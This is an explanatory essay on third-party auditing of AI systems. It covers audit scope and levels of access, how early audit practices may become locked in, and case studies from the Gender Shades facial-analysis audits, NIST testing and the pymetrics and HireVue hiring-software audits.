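# Third-party auditing of AI systems: why it is hard and whether early practice sets lasting precedents

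## What an AI audit is and how an early practice can last

A third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination against stated criteria by an outside body that neither built the system nor uses it. The auditor reports to those who must rely on the result, such as hospitals buying software, regulators, insurers, or job applicants whom a program has ranked. They can seldom look inside the system and have reason to doubt the seller's account of it. Accountants and food inspectors have long done comparable work, but AI auditing is still new. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of AI components built into larger systems, found that over 66% of the audits were still concepts or proposals and that most had no external auditor.

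Auditors and companies may keep the habits they form at this stage even after the conditions that produced them change. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced models had mostly seen only the models' inputs and outputs. They warned that later rules could adopt this limited access as the standard.

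### Audits and their neighbours

The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) defines an audit as an orderly, independent and documented way of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets a set of requirements. An evaluation is narrower and tests what a model does or can do. For example, asking a chatbot a thousand medical questions and counting the right answers is an evaluation. The count can serve as evidence in an audit only after someone has set how many right answers the chatbot needs. An audit also gives its readers assurance, which means some reason to be confident in the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance.

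ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had received such a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations govern their AI work. Schellman Compliance, an accredited firm, issued it. The certificate covers Anthropic's management system, including its policies, assigned responsibilities and testing routines, but does not certify any particular Claude model.

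An incident investigation starts from something that has gone wrong and works backwards to the causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board does this when a self-driving car crashes. Its investigators can explain a crash even if no rule was broken.

Auditors also classify audits by who conducts them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from AI. A company's ethics team does a first-party audit when it checks the company's own product. A public agency that tests a face recognition system for bias before buying it is doing a second-party audit, because it has a contract with the seller and is checking whether the seller is keeping to it. The US Food and Drug Administration does a third-party audit when it examines a medical AI tool before the tool reaches the market.

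Writers on AI disagree about what "third-party" means. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reserves the term for auditors whom the audited organisation has not hired, including journalists, and calls hired auditors "external". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise classes contractors working for the developer as second-party. Raji and colleagues, by contrast, include bodies hired for the job among third parties, and note that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. The disagreement is about money and independence. Academics whom nobody hired did some of the best-known AI audits, and vendors paid for others, so comparing them requires a broad definition that covers any outside body, with a separate note of who paid.

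### Criteria, scope, evidence, conclusion, publication

The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policies. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an auditor must be able to reach an unambiguous opinion on each criterion, using evidence that he or she can get. Many AI principles, such as "the system is fair", do not meet this requirement.

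Scope is the set of systems, dates, harms and questions that the audit covers. Evidence consists of records, statements and measurements that somebody else could check, and auditors usually work from a sample because their time and money are limited. The auditor then makes a finding on each criterion and draws an overall conclusion from the findings. Publication determines who learns of the conclusion. If the auditor reports a serious fault only to the company, outsiders have nothing to rely on.

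Of these parts, scope gets the least attention from readers, yet it alone can decide the verdict. Suppose a hospital group buys an alarm that reads patients' charts and warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The criterion is that the alarm must catch at least 90% of the patients who go on to develop sepsis. An auditor examines six months of records from the adult wards and finds that the alarm caught 940 of 1,000 such patients, or 94%, so it passes. A second auditor uses the same criterion, method and six months but includes the children's wards, where the alarm caught 120 of 200 more cases. The combined rate is 1,060 out of 1,200, or about 88%, so the alarm fails.

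Neither auditor made a mistake, and nobody changed the software. The results differ only because the two reports cover different wards, so whoever chooses the wards has a large influence on the result. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a reader's mistake of treating a conclusion about a part as if it held for the whole. Real audits can have equally specific scopes. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covered four named AI services, and a follow-up audit a year later produced no findings. That result is not evidence either way about AWS services outside those four.

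### What the auditor can reach

Casper and colleagues sort access by what it lets an auditor do. With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (how much a result would shift if one of those numbers changed), and can train the model further to see what changes. Partial views in between are called grey-box access.

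Outside-the-box access is access to what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of how customers use it, and the developer's own test results. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor might also ask for system logs, board minutes and staff interviews.

The sepsis alarm shows why these kinds of access can't all be ranked on one scale. With black-box access, an auditor could enter children's charts and see that the alarm fails to go off. White-box access might reveal which entries in a chart the alarm depends on. But to learn that the vendor had trained it on hardly any children, the auditor would need the training records. In Casper and colleagues' scheme, even full white-box access does not let an auditor assess the training data or the developer's methods. (Usage varies here too, since Brundage and colleagues count training data as part of white-box access.)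 Experiments are needed to show how much more auditors find with each kind of access.

### Why a boiler is easier

An AI system is harder to audit than a boiler, which an inspector can check against a pressure limit and which stays much the same in the days after it passes. An AI system's behaviour depends on what people give it, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>80</sup> sequences of twenty words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to test. Auditors therefore pick inputs that they judge relevant, and Casper and colleagues observe that this choice biases the results. A developer who knows the test can also correct the system's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

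An AI audit can also go out of date quickly. Company accounts describe a year that has ended, but an AI company may change the model, the software around it or the way customers access it soon after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

The harm an error causes also depends on how the model is used. The same language model may draft one person's emails and advise another about chest pain, and the same error is a nuisance in the first case and dangerous in the second. An auditor who sees only the model has to guess how much harm its errors would cause.

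An accountant at least works from rules that the audited company also knows. For AI, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that technical standards are still developing, so it is unclear what requirements systems and their assessors should have to meet. Records are often poor as well. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional, so even an auditor with full access may find few records to examine.

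Only some of the difficulty of auditing AI comes from the technology. When Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in other fields, from nursing homes to children's toys, they found that nearly all had specific standards and that every one gave auditors some way to see confidential information. Laws or contracts could give AI auditors both, though they could not reduce the number of possible inputs to a system. Much early AI auditing has worked around missing standards and a lack of access, and it would be a poor outcome if those workarounds continued once auditors had both.

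### Four routes by which a practice could last

Social scientists have general terms for how early practices last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes path dependence as past decisions constraining present and future choices, and lock-in as the processes that make a choice hard to reverse once people have settled into it. Casper and colleagues apply the idea to audits, writing that established norms often become "sticky" in regulation. Brundage and colleagues call early norms about access and disclosure a form of "soft law", which affects what formal overseers can later ask for. Both claims are forecasts that need a mechanism, and there are at least four candidates.

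Legislators can write an early practice into law. When they have to define an audit in a few lines, they will naturally look for something people already do, since it is evidently possible and already described. Changing the practice then means changing the law. Companies have an interest in which practice legislators adopt. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying of the European Union over its draft AI Act. Google argued that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

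A measure can also become the target that developers train for. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that once a metric is used to decide compliance, people work on the metric instead of the outcome it stood for. If the vendor of the sepsis alarm knew that auditors looked only at adult wards, it would have every reason to improve the alarm for adults. Raji and colleagues give the real case of Clearview AI, a face recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while legal objections to how it had collected its face images went unanswered. People then defend the measure, because companies that score well on it would lose by a change and everyone else could no longer compare results with earlier years. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) concedes that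 third-party audit can itself turn into "proxy compliance", where passing the check stands in for doing what the check was meant to verify.

The third route is through contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give assessors non-public information usually do so under bespoke agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Company lawyers have good reason to base each new agreement on the last one, so an assessor who wants more freedom to publish than the previous assessor had must argue for an exception. This may be the most effective of the four routes, and it is the hardest to observe because the agreements that would show the copying are private.

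Finally, an early practice can last because a profession forms around it. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. In June 2026 it launched a consortium to prepare for a recognised profession. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the first tasks as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assessors need. People who have passed an examination in a method, and firms that sell it, have a reason to keep it in use. The government recognised this risk in its roadmap and held back from certifying assurance processes, partly because a certificate might imply a consensus that does not exist. A profession can also help end a bad method, because it gives practitioners a body with the standing to retire it.

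Good practice can last through any of these routes as easily as bad practice. For example, lawmakers can model a law on a careful audit, and a contract template can include generous publication rights.

### Three tests of a lasting precedent

The claim that an early practice set a precedent is causal, and it is easy to make without enough evidence. Three tests help to check it.

An early audit practice counts as copied only if a later audit, law, contract or standard shares a specific feature with it, such as the same measure, the same limit on access or the same clause about publication. A general similarity, such as both audits looking for bias, is not enough.

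Similarity between two audits doesn't show that one copied the other, because the same pressures may have produced both. Casper and colleagues note that developers fear leaks and embarrassment and so have strong incentives to restrict access. Ten companies could therefore each arrive at black-box audits without imitating one another. Better evidence of copying would be a citation, a drafting history, reused wording, or the same people working on both audits. Where contracts are secret, copying may have happened even if no one can trace it.

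**Did the practice survive after its defects were known?** A practice's survival suggests lock-in when someone has published a serious fault in it and those in charge could have changed course but didn't. Survival alone is not a sign of lock-in, since people keep many old practices because they work. This test needs time, so it can't show whether an arrangement only a few months old is locked in.

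## Facial analysis: the Gender Shades audits and what they measured

Facial analysis software estimates attributes such as age or gender from a photograph of a face. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that label a face as male or female. In April and May 2017 they ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament through each product and counted the errors. The companies had not agreed to the test, but the researchers did not need their permission because the products were sold through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send in an image and get back a label. The researchers had only this black-box access, the same as any customer.

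Buolamwini and Gebru set no pass mark. Their unstated criterion was that a product should work about equally well for everyone, so Gender Shades was a looser kind of audit than ISO's definition describes. They were also not wholly independent of the companies, since Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and Microsoft made the product that performed best. But the photographs came from parliamentary websites, so anyone could rebuild the set and repeat the test.

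### An image set balanced by skin type and gender

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing image sets and found that both contained mostly people with lighter skin, who made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of Adience, a set for testing gender classifiers. Of the 500 people in IJB-A, only 4.4%, or about 22, were women with darker skin. A product tested on IJB-A could misclassify all of these women and still score above 95%.

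Gender Shades built its own benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing products, from portraits of members of parliament. Members of parliament are public figures, and their official portraits carry few copyright restrictions. The paper used countries whose parliaments had a high share of women: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin.

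Buolamwini and Gebru sorted the faces by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and each contains a wide range of skin tones. Three people labelled every portrait on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale that dermatologists use, and a dermatologist made the final decision. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. The finished set was 21.3% darker-skinned women, 25.0% darker-skinned men, 23.3% lighter-skinned women and 30.3% lighter-skinned men. They used only two gender labels because the products did, and acknowledged that this left out transgender people.

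### The error rates of 2017

The products came from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. These are the shares of faces that each one labelled with the wrong gender in 2017:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
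| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A company could have quoted only the last column and called its product about 90% accurate. Splitting the results by gender or skin type alone would have revealed part of the problem, but splitting them by both showed where the errors were concentrated. IBM's product misclassified roughly 94 of 271 darker-skinned women and about one of 385 lighter-skinned men. Face++ made the fewest errors on darker-skinned men, so skin type alone could not have explained the pattern.

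Photo quality can't account for most of the gap, even if the African parliaments had worse photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistently lit and included 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. On these portraits, Microsoft's product made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

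Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine why the products made more errors on darker-skinned faces. The companies' documentation did not mention training data, and two of the three products returned a gender label without a confidence score. The researchers suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training images, but they would have needed access to the training data to test this.

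### Named and unnamed companies a year later

Buolamwini and Gebru followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper, with the company names removed, to all three companies. The names became public in February 2018, when the *New York Times* covered the study. IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

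Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap here is the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between a product's worst and best group:

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
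| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

Overall error fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points at the three named companies, and no group lost accuracy as results for darker-skinned women improved.

IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is unusually direct evidence that being named caused the improvement. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had measured those two in 2017 and they may have been improving as well. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them for particular reasons, Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to police and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit.

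IBM ran a replica of the test and reported 3.46% error on darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Both numbers can be correct, but a customer who does not know about the cut-off cannot reconcile them.

### Smaller gaps on gender, large gaps on age

By 2019, some legislative proposals in the United States would have made results like these a condition for approving facial software. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru, Buolamwini and colleagues argued against this. Gebru and Buolamwini, the original auditors, were now warning about how others might use their method.

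They built a new set, CelebSET, from photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups, with ten smiling and ten unsmiling pictures of each person. In October 2019 they tested Microsoft and Amazon, which earlier audits had covered, and Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered. This time they tested five tasks. The table gives the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the four groups, in percentage points:

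| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age, within eight years | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smiling or not | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no accuracy gap between groups when classifying gender, the task on which auditors had publicly embarrassed them. When classifying age, both were far less accurate for darker-skinned women than for their best group. Clarifai's gap in classifying gender was similar to the gaps found in 2017. *Saving Face* cautiously concluded that outside audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors publicly test.

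The gender figures are strong evidence that the audited companies had fixed the problem on the audited task. Microsoft's 0.25 points amounts to a single wrong answer among 1,600 photographs. The age figures are harder to interpret. Nobody had measured the age gap before 2018, so the companies may have narrowed it and still had a large gap left. Estimating age is also harder, and all three products did worst on it. The celebrities' average age ranged from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, so some of the gap may come from age instead of skin type or gender. Clarifai, which had never been audited, had a smaller age gap than the other two, so a lack of auditing can't be the whole explanation. The results fit the claim that companies improved only on what auditors had tested, but they cannot establish it with three companies and no earlier figures.

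### How a benchmark turns into a target

A company with a published error rate of 34.7% wants to lower it before someone repeats the test. The quickest way is to collect more photographs of the group with the highest error rate, label them for the task being tested and retrain the model. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all publicly stressed better data as the remedy. But photographs labelled only by gender don't train a model to estimate age, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks. Once the score improves and press coverage fades, the company has little reason to spend money on a gap that nobody has published.

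The improvement may not even extend to other faces. *Gender Shades* contained everything a company needed to rebuild the image set, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that products might have become fitted to those portraits. The photographs behind CelebSET were already public, and *Saving Face* predicted that companies would eventually train on such images, making the test obsolete.

Secret test images solve part of this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition on large collections of government photographs that developers never see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes tuning a product to those images as especially unlikely. Companies can still optimize for what NIST measures and advertise their results. Biometric Update's 2022 article *Idemia claims fairest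 facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports the French company's claim that NIST's results showed its software to be more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors.

Aiming at a measure does some good if the measure is sound. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that NIST's tests had helped the firm find and reduce differences between racial groups. The Federation followed eight companies through successive NIST tests and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had narrowed their gaps by region of birth, sex and age, while those of the Chinese company SenseTime had grown. So a public measure influences some companies, but others can ignore it.

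### Privacy, consent and other dilemmas

To test whether software works for a minority, an auditor needs photographs of people from that minority, and *Saving Face* shows how this creates a privacy problem. The database behind CelebSET had fewer Black celebrities than white ones. To fill equal groups, the auditors had to draw more heavily on the Black celebrities, so a given photograph of a Black person was twice as likely to end up in the test as one of a white person. The celebrities had not consented, and the auditors had no practical way to ask them. If people could withdraw later, the test would change and its results would not be comparable from year to year.

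Companies responding to audits face the same problem on a larger scale. *Gender Shades* prompted IBM to assemble a collection called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to have their faces in a recognition dataset.

An auditor also has to put each person into a category, and a company can equalise its results across the chosen categories while doing badly on one the auditor left out. CelebSET was balanced by gender and skin type but not by age, so a company could have closed its gaps by improving only on older darker-skinned men.

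Publishing the names of audited companies can also make later audits harder. IBM removed facial recognition from its public API in September 2019, and Kairos put its services behind an expensive paywall. Developers could no longer casually pick up a flawed product, but auditors lost access too, even though business customers might still be using the software. Auditors can do black-box testing without a company's consent only while the company sells access to anyone who wants it.

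*Saving Face* also called for audits of how companies work, citing studies in which tax authorities in Australia and Malaysia improved compliance by examining companies' procedures as well as their returns. In the celebrity-naming task, for example, CelebSET could measure whether a product recognised the 80 people in it, but couldn't show whom the developers had counted as celebrities. Clarifai's list was 74.5% white and included no one labelled Hispanic. The auditors estimated from a dataset Microsoft had released that its list was 37.3% white. Amazon did not disclose its list.

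### What accuracy left out

Buolamwini and Gebru were worried about police use of face recognition, and cited an estimate that the networks used by US law enforcement covered at least 117 million Americans. Their audit measured whether software could tell men from women in official portraits. Critics of accuracy audits can fairly object that the test did not cover wrongful arrest, consent or surveillance, and *Gender Shades* itself stated that it did not deal with consent or redress. Testers of frontier models also cover harms unevenly.

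By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition errors, mostly of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a partly hidden, hooded face and police steered the victim towards identifying him. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams based on a video in which shadow obscured the thief's face. Nobody could have predicted either arrest from a product's score on well-lit portraits. More accurate software might have prevented the false matches, but it would not have corrected the police work, and it also makes surveillance more effective.

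*Saving Face* takes the objection further, arguing that gender classification can harm people even when the label is correct and that it has no category for people who are neither male nor female. Auditors who press companies to classify everyone's gender equally well risk making the task itself seem legitimate.

Defenders of the audits can point out that civil liberties campaigners and Amazon shareholders cited *Gender Shades* when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and that Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Microsoft stopped selling to police until a federal law was in place, and Amazon announced a pause of at least a year. These decisions came more than two years after the first audit, during nationwide protests over racial justice, so the protests probably explain the timing better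 than the audits do. But the audits had given campaigners figures to use. Police kept using face recognition, since other companies, such as Clearview AI, went on selling it.

The link to NIST is better documented. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, list an earlier version of *Gender Shades* and *Actionable Auditing* among the studies that motivated their work. They also point out that neither audit tested face recognition, although people repeatedly cited both as evidence against it. A gender classifier sorts a single photograph into a category, whereas face recognition scores how alike two photographs are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold.

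NIST's test covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. False positives, in which the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. False negatives, in which it misses a true match, usually varied by a factor of less than three. In police searches, false positives put the wrong person under suspicion, so NIST's test came much closer than Gender Shades to measuring the harm that worried Buolamwini and Gebru.

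### Which parts of the design later testers kept

NIST still reports results for combined demographic groups. *FRTE Demographics*, its standing page of results from the vendor test now called FRTE, compares 50 groups formed by crossing five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. In a March 2026 test of iris recognition, NIST also reported results for race combined with sex. NIST had compared men and women before *Gender Shades*, but its 2019 citation of the paper is good, though not conclusive, evidence that the paper influenced its use of combined groups. NIST did not adopt the Fitzpatrick scale. It used the information that came with its photographs, which was country of birth or, for police mugshots, race.

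Later audits moved away from the percentage-point gap between groups as the main measure. NIST's false positive table mostly uses ratios, such as the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, and NIST reports false positives and false negatives separately. Auditors of hiring software compare the share of each group that a program selects. The same product can look better or worse depending on the measure. If errors fall from 4% to 2% for women and from 2% to 1% for men, the gap halves but the ratio stays the same.

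The threshold complicates this further. Suppose a system wrongly matches one in 5,000 pairs of strangers from one group and one in 1,000 from another. Its owner can raise the threshold until the second group's rate falls to one in 5,000, but the system will then miss more true matches in both groups. Grother and colleagues work through this case and insist on reporting both error rates at one fixed threshold. The problem remains open. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the company Fime and academic partners, which found that no single fairness measure is reliable.

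Repeated testing has also continued, but NIST did not get the idea from *Actionable Auditing*, since it was running face recognition tests long before 2018. Developers may send NIST a new version every four months, but they choose whether to take part, and some don't. *Gender Shades* tested companies' systems without giving them that choice, and official testing has not adopted this practice.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the most accurate algorithm in March 2025 produced 358 times as many false positives for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. That figure is noisy because it compares two small groups, and mislabelled photographs may inflate it. Across the ten best algorithms, the average false positive rate for West Africans was about 23 times that for Eastern Europeans. Klare put the difference his company sees between racial groups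 in practice at about 1.5 times. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities persisted in September 2026. NIST now also tests age estimation, the task with the widest gaps in *Saving Face*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* found in May 2026 that disparities were falling among the newest algorithms. NIST does not list gender classification among its ongoing tests.

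Audits still rely on high-quality photographs after six years of criticism. NIST's demographic figures come from portraits and airport images, not surveillance video. This seems to reflect a shortage of material more than lock-in, since nobody has a large collection of low-quality photographs with reliable names and demographic details.

In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, published a test of the facial recognition software that British police use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. At a lower threshold setting, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. Among Black people, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, a difference that the overall figure would have hidden.

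Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed that the bias had been known for over a year. Police forces had successfully lobbied against a measure to address it, complaining that the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not been told. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, then bought a new algorithm that it described as having no statistically significant bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A UK Parliament committee later wrote to ask whether forces outside a pilot were still using the old one. IBM had earlier replaced its product within ten weeks of Buolamwini and Gebru telling it that they were going to publish.

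## Hiring software: from audits paid for by vendors to New York City's audit law

Buolamwini and Gebru had to choose their own measure of unequal treatment, but auditors of hiring software could use an existing one. US federal agencies published it in 1978, in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, long before companies sold software that ranks job applicants. Two software vendors relied on it when they paid for audits in 2020, and New York City then based an audit law on the same calculation.

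### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a hiring test. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group (guidelines quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). This employer would have reached 0.80 by selecting 24 women.

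Neither a low ratio nor a high one settles whether an employer has discriminated illegally. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many US civil rights laws at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports critics' view that 0.8 is an arbitrary compromise with no empirical basis. But an employer whose ratio falls below 0.8 may have to justify the test to a regulator, so employers and vendors have good reason to treat the threshold as binding.

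The impact ratio takes no account of sample size, so at the same rates it is 0.70 whether there are 100 men and 100 women or 1,000 of each. With 100 of each, the usual statistical test gives a z-score of about 1.5, below the 1.96 that statisticians commonly require, so chance could explain the difference. With 1,000 of each, the z-score is about 4.6 and chance is a very poor explanation.

High selection rates can also make a disparity look small. An employer that passes 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.84, although it rejects women four times as often as men. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the successful applicants can do the job, so an employer that chose at random would usually score close to 1.0, given enough applicants.

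### pymetrics opens its code

pymetrics, a New York company, sold employers a hiring test made of twelve short computer games. An employer's best performers in a job, typically 50 to 100 people, played the games first. A model then learned how their play differed from that of a comparison group and scored applicants by their resemblance to the good performers. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a separate group of past players, usually more than 10,000, who had given their sex and race. The company promised to release only models with impact ratios of at least 0.8 at its two usual cut-off scores.

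In 2020 pymetrics paid computer scientists at Northeastern University to check this promise. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, set five questions:

- Did the code calculate the impact ratio correctly for each of the seven sex and race groups?
- Did the models use sex or race as an input?
- Could a client get a biased model past the checks by supplying distorted data?
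- Could a careless or malicious employee do so?
- Did pymetrics prepare its data in a way that could make the fairness check misleading?

The auditors had far more access than *Gender Shades* had. pymetrics gave them internal manuals and eight notebooks (documents that combine code with its results). Seven came from completed client projects, and one of those included the data used to train and test the model. pymetrics itself selected five of the notebooks at random, so the auditors had to trust its selection. They later watched an employee build and release a model, and saw that the process matched the code they had read.

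The code calculated the ratios correctly and did not use sex or race as inputs. The auditors also tried to get a biased model through by manipulating data, but none of their attempts succeeded. One scenario they considered was a client who has one employee play the games 50 times and passes the results off as those of 50 people.

The auditors found that the software would not stop a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the fairness check and uploading a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors thought this was reasonable because two people would have to collude to release a biased model on purpose.

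The question about data preparation best shows the value of the access, because nobody could have tested it by playing the games from outside. Some players skip games, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that missing data was more common in some racial groups than in others, so this shortcut might have distorted the fairness check. They filled the gaps by several other methods and recalculated the ratios. The model still passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

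Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, but the audit had large limits, which they stated. Under the contract, they could not question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups, or pymetrics' decision to test models for bias after training them. The contract also excluded combined groups such as Black women. The auditors did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered outside their expertise. They also could not directly check whether the past players resembled the people who would apply for a given job.

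Combined groups were excluded partly because of the old guideline. pymetrics had been interested in studying these groups, but federal regulators did not recognise them. According to Wilson and colleagues, a company that chose a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could face a legal dispute. *Gender Shades* had already shown that separate figures for sex and skin type can miss large differences between combined groups.

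Payment by the audited company is a conflict of interest in any field, and the auditors took unusual care in handling it. The money went to the university as a grant, all of it before pymetrics saw the findings. pymetrics had 30 days to fix any fault before the auditors could discuss it publicly, but the auditors kept the final say over what they wrote. They didn't tell the company which tests they planned. Wilson's public web page, *Algorithm Audits*, presents materials from the audit, and the paper lists the contract, the budget and the lead auditor's non-compete agreement among the documents anyone can inspect.

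Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. The paper states that these four contributed to the background and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. Readers have to trust that statement, though the published contract makes it easier to believe.

The auditors also considered the precedent they would set. They worried that if they worked for free, people would come to regard only unpaid audits as objective, which would shut out auditors without other funding. They hoped other companies would copy the arrangement.

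### HireVue's audit and its press release

HireVue sold software that scored job applicants' recorded video interviews and games. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, which carried out an audit in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and states that the audit was not comprehensive. The audit excluded assessments that HireVue built around a client's own measures of job success.

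ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. It asked HireVue's staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked these concerns and agreed on a list of tasks.

The conversations revealed a problem that an impact ratio might not have shown. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech to score automatically. An analysis prompted by the audit showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. In response, HireVue let the algorithm score short answers too. That closed the gap in how often each group was sent to human scorers, but ORCAA published no figures on how these candidates scored afterwards. It also published no impact ratios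 for any HireVue assessment, and it accepted the company's word on which fixes were complete.

HireVue's own testing was better than the four-fifths rule in one respect, because it considered sample size and statistical significance as well as the ratio. HireVue would have classed the example of 30 men and 21 women as inconclusive, since it wanted at least 400 people, and would then have advised the client not to reject anyone based on the assessment.

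The dispute began with HireVue's publicity. ORCAA had written that "the assessments" worked as advertised on fairness and bias, referring to the ready-made assessments it had examined. In its press release of 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) quoted this finding but replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", which made a finding about one use appear to cover the company's whole range.

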